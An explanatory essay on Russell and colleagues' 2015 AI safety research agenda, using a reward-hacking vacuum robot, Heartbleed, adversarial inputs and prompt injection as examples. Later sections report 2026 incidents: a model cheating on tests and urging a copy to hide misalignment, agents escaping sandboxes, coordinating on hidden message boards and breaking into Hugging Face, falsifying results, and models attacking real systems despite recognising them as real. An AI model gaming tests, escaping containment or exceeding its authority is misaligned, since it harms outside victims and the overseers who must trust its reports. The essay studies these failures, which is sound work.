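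Russell and colleagues add that a literal translation would be "highly unsatisfactory" anyway, because legislators expect people to apply the law flexibly, case by case. For example, a park rule against vehicles need not mention ambulances, since any sensible warden will let one in. The January text stopped there, but by December they had added the reason that the people who interpret the law presumably already have "background value systems that artificial agents may lack". This improves the argument by locating the difficulty in what the law leaves unsaid, which a longer or more careful translation would also leave unsaid.

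### Goodhart's law

Developers can avoid writing out a full set of values by using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to receive more. Russell and colleagues expect this approach to cause problems through an effect like Goodhart's law. In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, while discussing monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. People usually quote a more general version of the law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

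The vacuum cleaner's score, *C*, equals what people care about, *D* − *R*, plus *U*. A weak robot that can only choose where to drive cannot affect *U*, so any increase in its score is a real improvement. A stronger robot that discovers it can dump dirt can also raise *U*, and it gets the highest scores by dumping the most. The measure has the same flaw for both robots, but only the stronger one can exploit it. This is why Russell and colleagues expect the problem when systems become "very capable and general", and why a reward that worked well for one system can fail for its successor.

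The research priorities paper raises a more direct concern than dumping dirt, which is that agents may manipulate or take control of their reward signal. The textbook rules this out by definition. It scores an agent on the state of the environment, not on the agent's opinion of its own performance, because an agent could otherwise succeed simply "by deluding itself". But a real robot gets its reward from a device. If a camera counts the clean squares, the robot can spend its first step covering the lens with a photograph of a clean floor and then earn 10 points on each of the other 99 steps, for a total of 990 instead of the 955 it would get for cleaning honestly.

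The clean-floor score is sound as a definition, but a robot that can reach the camera can still cheat on it. The weakness comes from modeling the agent as separate from its environment, which includes the scoring system. The long-term agenda lists research on agents that are part of their own environment, along with other unsolved problems in decision theory, such as how to reason with limited computing power.

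### Learning what people want by watching them

Another approach is to have the system work out the values itself. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes somebody's behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. A reward explains the behavior if the person could not have gotten more reward by acting differently.

A robot could watch a person sweep the ten squares once, empty the dustpan into a bin and sit down. This behavior doesn't fit the goal of collecting as much dirt as possible, because one cleaning earns only 10 points under that goal and the dumping routine earns 60. It fits the goal of having clean squares, where one cleaning earns 955 points and the alternatives earn 680 and 330. The robot can therefore reject the faulty requirement without anyone pointing out the fault.

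The same example shows a weakness of the method, which is that several goals can fit the same behavior. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because every action would then be equally good. So does a wish to sit down as soon as the floor looks presentable. The robot also rejected the dirt-collecting goal only by assuming that the person knew about the dumping routine and could have carried it out. Someone who valued collected dirt but never thought of dumping it would have behaved the same way.

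The inference therefore depends on a theory of how the person acts. In January Russell and colleagues described the observed actor as "assumed to be a reinforcement learner itself", and by December as "rational or nearly rational". Neither describes people especially well. Russell and colleagues mention alternatives, including other models of how people think and methods that imitate the way humans acquire ethical values. In the notation of the theorem, inverse reinforcement learning moves much of the difficulty from ψ to φ. The designer no longer has to state what people want, but has to make correct assumptions about how what they want affects what they do.

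The grants survey lists further drawbacks of learned ethics. People may be unable to inspect what the system has learned, and the system may misread the context or fit its examples too closely. The survey suggests reviewing the learned content by hand and testing it in simulations before anybody builds a superintelligence. Goodhart's law applies to the simulation results if developers train the system to do well on them.

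### GPT-5.6 Sol and the disputed test results

In June 2026 an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much this kind of behavior can damage a measurement. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day.

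METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions, and these revealed information about the secret tests grading its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* omits the qualification about the setup and calls the rate the highest ever recorded.

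The time horizon then depended on what METR did with the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same model and the same runs. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The longest tasks take a person about a day, so any figure in the hundreds of hours is an extrapolation. Excluding the disputed runs did not help much either, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

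METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Because its independent measurement failed, it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI, the company it was evaluating, to judge that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals.

Counting the cheating as success is like rewarding the vacuum cleaner for the dirt it collects. The graders' tests stand in for a working program, as dirt in the container stands in for a clean floor, and the model found a way to pass the tests without writing a working program. METR tested the finished model but did not train it, so the results don't show which rewards, if any, taught the model to do this. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Some of the fault may therefore lie with instructions that failed to rule out a shortcut,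 in which case the evaluators' own requirements, ψ, were faulty.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

METR found the visible misbehavior reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch something worse. METR partly credits OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Such training would reward a model for reasoning that looks innocent, and by Goodhart's law the reasoning would then stop being a reliable sign of what the model is doing. For the same reason, a future model with a much lower rate of detected cheating might be more honest or might only be better at hiding it, and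 METR warns that an ordinary test before release cannot show which.

The stakes are not confined to test scores. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in another evaluation broke into the company Hugging Face.

### Goals that nobody wrote

The person who wrote the vacuum cleaner's instruction to collect as much dirt as possible made the mistake. The developers of a large AI model instead write a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs score well. They do not write the goal that results from training, if it can be called a goal.

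The pre-2016 sources already allowed for this. Russell and Norvig noted in 1995 that a designer's performance measure is not part of the agent's program, and that the agent may contain no representation of its goals. The grants survey describes a capable system as having preferences, which "might be intended by the designer or not".

A robot can learn an unintended goal even when the reward is right. Suppose developers train a cleaning robot with the clean-squares score in a thousand rooms where the dirt always lies along the walls. A robot that learns to keep floors clean and one that learns to keep only the edges clean earn the same points in all of these rooms, so the reward doesn't favor either. If the developers end up with the edge-cleaner and sell it, it will clean the edges of a kitchen and leave the crumbs in the middle. Even a careful review of the reward would not have revealed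 this problem.

The priorities document does not clearly assign this failure to one category. Validity concerns a system that meets its formal requirements, and the edge-cleaner does not meet the requirement of a clean floor. That suggests verification, where the short-term agenda puts the question of whether a learning agent "will learn to satisfy its design criteria". But the long-term agenda discusses "unexpected generalization" under validity, including how a system's learned version of a human concept will hold up in radically new situations and whether people could use reliably learned concepts to define safe tasks.

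The long-term section on validity calls strong guarantees for machine learning "an area we highlighted for short-term validity research", but the magazine's short-term section on validity never mentions them. The January text has the same gap. Its closest match is a sentence under short-term verification that calls for stronger statements about the performance of learning algorithms. Russell and colleagues cut that sentence before the magazine version, but left the stray reference in the 2016 preprint too. The corresponding passage in the grants survey refers instead to "reliable generalization of concepts", which the survey's own short-term section on validity doesn't discuss either. The reference most likely survived from an earlier draft. The authors had evidently not settled whether a learner's mistakes belong with bugs or with bad requirements.

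It is still reasonable to call such a failure builder error. The developers alone chose the thousand rooms, the reward and the release date. The agenda had listed unexpected generalization as a research problem by 2015, so a developer who trains a robot in one kind of room and sells it for use in all kinds cannot claim that the danger was unknown. Blaming the robot would also achieve little, since only the developers can retrain it or take it off the market.

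The case against starts from the word "error", which implies a step that a careful person would have done differently. Anyone can point to that step with the vacuum cleaner, but there may be none that anyone can identify with a large model, because developers have no reliable way to tell what a model has learned, and the statistical guarantees that might substitute for this are out of reach. Russell and Norvig's account of autonomy supports the same view. They write that if a manufacturer builds a clock to reset itself on the day its owner flies to Australia, the intelligence seems to belong to the designer and not to the clock. By the same reasoning, behavior that a system has picked up from its own experience belongs less to the designer. However, they were discussing credit for intelligence, and applying their reasoning to blame requires a further argument, since an employer can be responsible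 for what a trainee picks up on the job.

The objection shows that the failure was not a specification error, but it does not clear the builder of responsibility. The edge-cleaner's developers made the mistake of selling the robot after testing it only in rooms like the ones they had trained it in. Even a perfect ψ would not have prevented that. A funder who blames every such failure on bad requirements will fund work on better requirements, when the need is for ways to find out what a system has learned.

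GPT-5.6 Sol could belong in either group. OpenAI may have trained it on programming tasks with tests that a model could pass by cheating, which would be the vacuum cleaner problem on a larger scale. Or the tests may have been sound, and the model may have generalized in a way nobody intended. METR's results fit both explanations. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A flawed reward could have produced that behavior too, but no one would be able to trace it to a line in the specification that asked for it.

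## Security: the Heartbleed bug and the outside attacker

Russell and colleagues illustrate their section on security with two bugs from 2014, "Heartbleed" and "Bash", both in software with no AI. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many web servers use for secure "https" connections. It let anyone on the internet read part of a vulnerable server's memory, which could contain passwords and the secret keys that protect its connections.

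### A missing length check

In March 2012 OpenSSL's developers released a version with a feature called Heartbeat, which lets one computer check that the computer at the other end of a connection is still there. The first computer sends a short message, and the other sends the same content back. The message consists of one byte for its type, two bytes for the stated length of the content, the content itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding.

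An attacker could send one byte of content but state its length as 65,535 bytes, the largest number that fits in two bytes. A vulnerable server would not check the stated length against the actual content. It would send back the attacker's single byte followed by whatever was in the next 65,534 bytes of its memory.

The published standard for Heartbeat, which Seggelmann (2012), in *RFC 6520*, set out, requires a computer to discard any message whose stated length is too large. OpenSSL's code left out the comparison, and Henson, in *Commit 731f4314*, added it. If *p* is the stated length and *r* is the size of the message that actually arrived, the repaired server discards the message whenever

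1 + 2 + *p* + 16 > *r*.

For the attacker's message, *r* is 20 and the left side is 65,554, so the server drops it.

*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimated that between 24% and 55% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites were vulnerable when OpenSSL's developers disclosed the bug on April 7, 2014. The range is wide because many sites fixed the bug before anyone could scan them. The upper figure is based on the 60% of these sites that supported Heartbeat, 91% of which ran server software known to be affected. The lower figure is based on sites that offered two newer encryption protocols, which had arrived in the same OpenSSL release as Heartbeat. About 33% of the sites sampled offered them, and 73% of those ran affected software.

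At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites were vulnerable. So were printers, firewalls, security cameras and a cash-register system for pizza shops.

### A bug and an attack at once

Heartbleed was a clear verification failure. The standard, published in February 2012, set the right requirement, but the code did not meet it. An attempt to prove that the code followed the standard would have failed because the code never compared a message's stated length with its actual length. The bug did no damage until an outsider sent a message with a false length, so the same event was also an external attack.

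Russell and colleagues treat "freedom from bugs" as a defense against such attacks and propose a remedy close to verification. They cite DARPA's SAFE program, which aimed to build a computer whose hardware labels data and checks what programs do with it against a set of rules. A rule against reading past the end of a message would have stopped Heartbleed. A looser rule that only prevented reading past the end of the larger memory block that held the message might have let an attacker read data left over from earlier messages in that block.

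Heartbeat's designers meant it mainly for a variant of the encryption protocol that ordinary websites don't use. OpenSSL switched it on by default, and an operator who wanted to turn it off had to rebuild the library. Durumeric and colleagues blame this default for the scale of the disaster. In the priorities document's terms, the default is a question of validity, which neither a proof nor a safer computer would have settled, because most of these sites had no use for even a flawless Heartbeat.

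Server operators also affected how much harm followed. An attacker who had already copied a server's secret key could keep impersonating the site after its operator fixed the bug. The operator therefore had to create a new key, get a new certificate (the file that links the key to the site) and have the old certificate revoked. Of the popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after the disclosure, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month. Of those that did, 14% kept the old key, so the new certificate gave no protection. Dumitraș (2014) reports that after three weeks more than 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been reissued and more than 87% had not been revoked.

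Durumeric and colleagues then tried emailing the operators of the remaining vulnerable servers. They split the contacts into two groups at random and emailed one group nine days before the other. After eight days, 39.5% of the contacts in the first group had begun to fix their servers, compared with 26.8% of those not yet emailed. The priorities document's security section is about software and machines and does not include work on the people who maintain them.

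### Guerreschi's objection

In July 2015, Rufo Guerreschi responded line by line to Russell and colleagues' security section in the Trustless Computing Association's *IT security research needs for artificial intelligence and machine super-intelligence*. He argued that they overestimated how trustworthy the most secure existing and planned systems were. He thought this mistake could also undermine the work on verification, validity and control, since all of it depends on the underlying computer.

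Guerreschi objected in particular to the phrase "freedom from bugs". A flaw may be a backdoor that somebody put in on purpose rather than an accidental bug, and it is often impossible to prove which. A backdoor can also be added to a chip during manufacture, and later inspection may not reveal it. Guerreschi distrusted projects like SAFE because they came from defense agencies, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA had secretly corrupted technologies and standards. He wanted the public to be able to examine every critical component, from processor design to fabrication, so that systems could withstand attackers willing to spend tens or even hundreds of millions of euros.

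Russell and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They wrote that programs like SAFE "cannot eliminate all security flaws", because verification depends on the assumptions behind the specification. Formal proof also does better against backdoors than Guerreschi allowed. If a programmer breaks a proven requirement, even deliberately, the proof fails. Anyone who has the code and the proof can rerun the check without trusting the agency that paid for it. DARPA's hired attackers also failed to break into the verified quadcopter software.

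These replies answer Guerreschi's objection for software but not for sabotaged chips, because the seL4 team assumed that the hardware was sound and DARPA's tests excluded faulty hardware.

His own proposals also have a weakness. He wanted research into secure systems that would still let investigators in under due legal process, hoping this would give states less reason to sabotage them. But anyone who stole or copied the investigators' means of access could get in too. It would also be unclear whether an investigator counted as authorized, since the law would permit the access but the computer's owner would not.

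### Who counts as unauthorized

The definition of security refers to "unauthorized parties" without specifying whose authorization matters. The natural reading is that the owner decides, so the definition excludes the owner and anyone with the owner's permission, however much harm they do with the system.

Permission usually covers some uses and not others. A hospital clerk may be authorized to open patient records but not to sell them to a newspaper. If she sells them, the grants survey's question, "How can I prevent unauthorized access?", does not cover her, because her access was authorized. The definition could still cover her if a person counts as authorized only for particular purposes. The same uncertainty applies to a paying customer who talks a chatbot into breaking its maker's rules, because he is authorized to use the chatbot but not in that way.

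The definition requires intent but not malice. Durumeric and colleagues searched traffic from four networks for attempts to exploit Heartbleed. They found none before the bug was disclosed, though their records covered only some of the preceding two years. The first attempt came about 21 and a half hours after the disclosure. By the end of April they had counted 5,948 attempts, two-thirds of which (3,964) came from a single service that tested websites for the bug.

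The researchers sent faulty Heartbeat messages to servers across the internet without asking the owners. They designed these messages so that a vulnerable server would send back only random padding. Two of the 59 people who personally answered their first round of emails still questioned whether the scan was legal. Read literally, the definition counts both the testing service and the researchers as unauthorized parties who manipulated other people's servers on purpose. It does not distinguish the research from the theft of 28 bitcoins, then worth about $6,500, that somebody else used Heartbleed to take from 12 customers of the exchange BTCJam.

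### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The short-term section on security is only three paragraphs long, but AI plays several different roles in it.

| What the section covers | Role of AI | What fails if things go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI in critical jobs, as a growing share of what attackers can aim at | Target | The AI system |
| Low-level flaws like Heartbleed | Possible target | Any software, including the software that AI runs on |
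| AI techniques used in cyberattacks | Weapon | The victim's computer, which may contain no AI |
| Detecting intrusions, analyzing malware, finding exploitable code | Defense | The protected computer, if the AI misses the attack |
| Networked AI systems that must judge which others to trust | Target and defense | A system that trusts the wrong partner |

Attacks that use AI fit the security heading poorly, because the four headings are meant for AI systems that fail to perform as desired. A criminal's AI that breaks into a bank is performing as the criminal desires, and he may be its lawful owner. An unauthorized party has manipulated only the bank's system. Later writers usually class such attacks as misuse.

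Russell and colleagues call it "not implausible" that cyberattacks between "states and private actors" will be a risk factor for harm from AI in the near future, but they don't specify whether the AI would be the weapon or the target. Guerreschi found the wording too weak and claimed that powerful states were already using AI in their attacks.

The defensive uses are hard to separate from the offensive ones, because a program that searches code for exploitable bugs is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Much therefore depends on who finds a bug first. A Google employee found Heartbleed on March 21, 2014, and Google repaired its own servers that day. The Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently 12 days later, on April 2, although the bug had been in released software for two years. A few large companies received private warnings, but Cisco and the makers of the Ubuntu operating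 system learned of it at the same time as the public and the attackers.

In the long-term agenda, Russell and colleagues are unsure whether AI will make security easier or harder overall, but they suggest that "from a cryptographic perspective" the contest seems to favor defenders. Defenders do have the advantage in cryptography, because each bit they add to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try and requires very little extra computation from the defender. But this advantage may count for little in practice, since attackers who used Heartbleed didn't need to guess a key when the server would send them data from its memory.

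### Inputs made to fool a trained model

Russell and colleagues do not mention inputs designed to fool a trained model in either of their sections on security, although researchers had already published such attacks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for a person to notice could make a network misidentify the object in a picture. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* cites that paper in its section on control. The passage describes the problem as "deep learning discontinuity/instability" and raises the question of what new risks this could create in an agent's behavior, but does not mention an attacker.

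A simplified classifier shows why an attacker is more dangerous than random noise. Suppose a program multiplies each of the *n* numbers in a picture by a weight, either *w* or −*w*, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. Random noise that moves every number up or down by ε mostly cancels out, typically shifting the total by about ε*w*√*n*. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all lower the total, which then falls by ε*wn*. The attacker's change is therefore √*n* times as effective as noise of the same strength, or nearly 400 times for a small color picture with 150,000 numbers.

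Real networks are more complicated, but the example helps explain how a system can pass every test with blurred and grainy pictures and still fail when somebody alters a picture on purpose. The statistical guarantees for learning systems don't prevent this either, because a network that errs on one picture in a million can err on every picture an attacker picks. In the notation of the verification theorem, the attacker has deliberately made φ false.

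Someone can manipulate a self-driving car by putting specially designed stickers on a stop sign, without exploiting a coding mistake or breaking into the car's computer. The paper's definition of security easily covers this attack. A researcher working from that definition in 2015 could have made adversarial inputs, as the field now calls them, the top priority, while one working from the paper's examples would have looked for more bugs like Heartbleed.

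### Instructions that arrive by email

Prompt injection is the version of this problem that affects language models. By 2025 companies were selling assistants that could read a user's email, browse the web and act on the user's behalf. An attacker can misuse such an assistant by putting instructions in an email or web page that it reads. For example, the attacker could send an email telling any AI system that reads it to forward the user's latest bank statement to a certain address. If the assistant obeys, the attacker gets the statement without breaking into any system.

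The "Bash" bug was an early example of a problem that language models now have. Bash, a program that runs commands on many servers, could be made to run commands that an outsider had hidden in text meant only as data. Its developers fixed the bug by changing how the program read that text. Language models have no such simple fix, because a user's request and a stranger's email reach the model in the same stream of text, and the model has to infer which sentences are instructions.

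Prompt injection was still an open problem in 2026. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions from outside sources, filter for suspicious text, and have the assistant ask the user before it does anything important. These measures make attacks fail more often, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Some designs give firmer guarantees by separating the part of the assistant that reads strangers' text from the part that can act, but the assistant can then do less with what it reads.

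The word "unauthorized" is an awkward fit for these attacks. Anyone may send an email to a public address, the mail server was right to accept it, and the user asked the assistant to read it. The sender had legitimate access but no authority to give the assistant orders.

Heartbleed was partly like this too, since anyone may connect to a public web server and send it a Heartbeat. But the standard defined exactly which messages a server had to refuse, and a programmer could enforce the rule with one comparison. Nobody has a comparable rule for email. "Please send the figures to Anna" may be a reasonable request from a colleague or an attempt to steal them, depending on who Anna is and what the user would want. A rule that separated the two would have to describe the user's wishes, so defending against prompt injection raises the problem of validity.

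The same weakness can cause harm without an attacker. A colleague might forward an old message containing the words "delete the previous versions", an instruction once meant for somebody else, and the assistant might delete the files. That would be an accident, because nobody intended to manipulate the assistant. A builder who can't remove the weakness can still limit the damage by letting the assistant read email and draft replies but not send or delete anything. The bank statement and the files would then stay where they were.

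## Attack from inside: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

An email assistant that can read messages but not send or delete anything is in a simple container. The long-term agenda extends this idea to systems that their own builders don't trust. Russell and colleagues write that if nobody has solved validity and control, it may be useful to create "containers" for AI systems that could do harm "in less controlled environments". Security researchers would then have to defend against attacks from "within" a system as well as from outsiders.

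### Containers in the 2015 documents

Russell and colleagues say that a container that works for all AI systems may be too hard to build. In that case, they suggest designing each system and its container together, so that the system's known strengths and weaknesses can shape the barriers around it.

The grants survey, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, has several pages on the subject. It covers isolation software, operators whom a system might talk into releasing it, and hardware that might leak signals by radio or vibration. It also proposes "tripwires", alarms that go off when, for example, a system uses memory or communication channels unexpectedly. It recommends such safeguards for tests of any potential superintelligence, even if validity and control seem to be solved.

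Two of the survey's requirements for a container are hard to satisfy together. It should be verifiably free of vulnerabilities, but it should also offer familiar tools and not slow work much, so that AI builders want to use it. Many of these conveniences require an opening in the container. The survey also lists the unsolved practical question of how to run a container on a large scale without accidentally connecting it to the internet.

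An attack from within blurs the line between builder error and external attack, because the attacker is the thing that the builder made.

### What happened

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit flaws in software. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet and apart from the other agents. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. The agents got out, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials and some private data.

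In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI traced the behavior back to May.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; they advise that it need not stop |
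| July 4–7 | Agents overload an internal service; OpenAI repairs it, which erases their messages, and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19–21 | A new alert leads OpenAI to its agents; it links them to the intrusion and says so publicly |

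On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its own agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the intrusion, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the independent account of the break-in. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model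 that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon METR had failed to measure reliably in June.

OpenAI withdrew the test, locked away the research model and paused some of its training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

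### The apparent motive

The instructions allowed each agent to exploit only one specified flaw in its target. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident.

Within hours the agents had found a way to produce correct answers by cheating. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal an answer key. OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions online. The two explanations are compatible, since the agents could have reached outside services while searching for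 solutions, then stayed after they had answers to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The evidence about motive comes from the agents' messages and written reasoning, which was far too much for three people to read in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyze most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded results, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI also set the dates under investigation and could remove confidential material. These limits make the account of motive provisional, but OpenAI confirmed that the feared check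 did not exist.

### The incident under each of the four headings

The agents' escape was a verification problem. OpenAI had tested the sandbox but had not proved it secure, and the agents found unknown flaws in a supporting service that they used to install software. The grants survey had called for containers to offer this kind of convenience. DARPA's quadcopter shows that stronger isolation is possible, since attackers could not get out of their part of its computer. However, the first message board, in May, did not depend on a flaw. The agents wrote notes to each other using access that OpenAI had given them for installing software. Even a service proven to match its specification would have carried those notes, unless someone had thought to forbid them.

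That omission and the impossible tasks belong under validity. So does the training, because OpenAI found that one run had increasingly rewarded the model for searching its surroundings for hidden files and grading code. Gaming an objective this way resembles the vacuum cleaner that dumps its own dirt, except that dumping raises the vacuum cleaner's score, while the agents were trying to meet a requirement that did not exist. OpenAI thinks the secret communication began when models it had trained to work in teams did so where it had not allowed teams, which is closer to the robot that learned to clean only the edges of rooms. A better ψ would have reduced the pressure to cheat, but it might not have removed the habit of teaming up.

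The break-in was plainly a security matter for Hugging Face, because an unauthorized party had deliberately manipulated its systems, but for OpenAI the attack came from within. The 2015 definition doesn't settle whether an agent can be a "party", and it is even harder to apply to what the agents did to each other. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems outside its task, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization and went ahead. This resembles an assistant mistaking a stranger's email for an order, except that both agents were OpenAI's. Some other agents read the board and refused to take part.

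In the section on control, Russell and colleagues predicted that a system pursuing almost any goal would tend to acquire resources such as information and "improved freedom of action". The agents did this, and some gathered credentials and access that had little to do with their own tasks. But the 2015 argument is about a single system protecting its ability to finish its task. It would not have predicted what happened on the message board, where agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs because the results would help the others.

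The control heading also covers whether people can still fix a system they built wrong, and here they could. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on July 19, and by July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models, although it found one more version running on July 29. The problem was that nobody had shut the agents down earlier. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine, so the attack was fading before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

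A tripwire had gone off on June 27, more than a week before the new message board existed, and people had decided to let the run continue. OpenAI had also built monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on this evaluation. It later estimated that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report says only that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary, published the same day, says "should have". None of the four headings covers staff who see an alarm and misjudge it, although the grants survey calls for plans for responding to one.

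### Accident or misuse

The break-in was an accident by the definitions that later became common. OpenAI's staff were running a safety test, not misusing AI, and the company describes the agents' actions as unintended and as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

The accident label fits less well from Hugging Face's side. In most accidents nobody is aiming at the victim, but here about 700 agents were, and at least one had written that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" before it continued. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". Hugging Face had to shut out the intruders and replace its credentials, as it would have after a crime. OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of agents the same way deliberately. Such an attack would count as misuse even if every step were identical, because the label depends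 on the person behind the agents, whom the victim usually cannot see.

"Unintended" also needs qualification. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack software, with safeguards reduced, and they attacked the wrong software. When OpenAI later tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, it found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had a good reason to leave these out, but doing so left the container and the people watching it as the main protection. "Accident" is still the better label, as long as it isn't taken to mean that no one was at fault.

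### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to three organizations. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

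These models reached the internet without breaking out of a container, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the container open. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They were instructed to break into a fictional target, and they mistook the real computers they came across for part of the exercise.

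This was a failure of validity, like the vacuum cleaner that swallows an earring, because φ, the assumption that everything the models could reach belonged to the simulation, was false. The mistake arose between two companies, and either could have checked the connection. The grants survey had considered whether people could put an AI system in a virtual environment without the system finding out. Anthropic had the reverse problem, because its models mistook a real environment for a virtual one.

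The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the breaches to a malfunction of the models, and the malfunction to the misconfiguration. This entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents was written by AI and does not represent the organization's official view. Its wording puts the fault in the models even though people had given them false information.

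Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. It contrasts them with OpenAI's case, where the agents exploited an unknown flaw to escape. The contrast is fair as far as the escape goes, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in drawing it. The models' later behavior fits Anthropic's description less well. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but Claude Mythos 5 did not. It wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It then published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

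Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real, and continued each time. Anthropic says that models that did this assumed the real system was part of the challenge. But it mentions that reasoning in only two of the four Opus runs, and a misconfigured network does not explain why the model continued in the other two.

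## Control: the self-driving car and the human driver

Control takes up two short paragraphs of the short-term agenda. Russell and colleagues write that people may want to keep "some form of meaningful human control" over certain safety-critical systems, especially vehicles and weapons. They mention two arrangements, human in the loop and human on the loop, without defining them. With a human in the loop, the system proposes an action and waits until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

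A system with a human in the loop stays still if the person does nothing, while a system with a human on the loop carries on. A car at 45 miles per hour covers 66 feet every second, so nobody could approve each movement of its steering wheel. The person in a self-driving test car is therefore on the loop.

Russell and colleagues call automated vehicles a "test-bed" for passing control between a machine and a person. They also want research on how to divide work in teams of people and computers, so that the computer hands over control in the right situations and people use their judgment on the decisions where it matters most. In 2018, an automated vehicle hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after the handover to its human driver came too late.

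### The crash in Tempe

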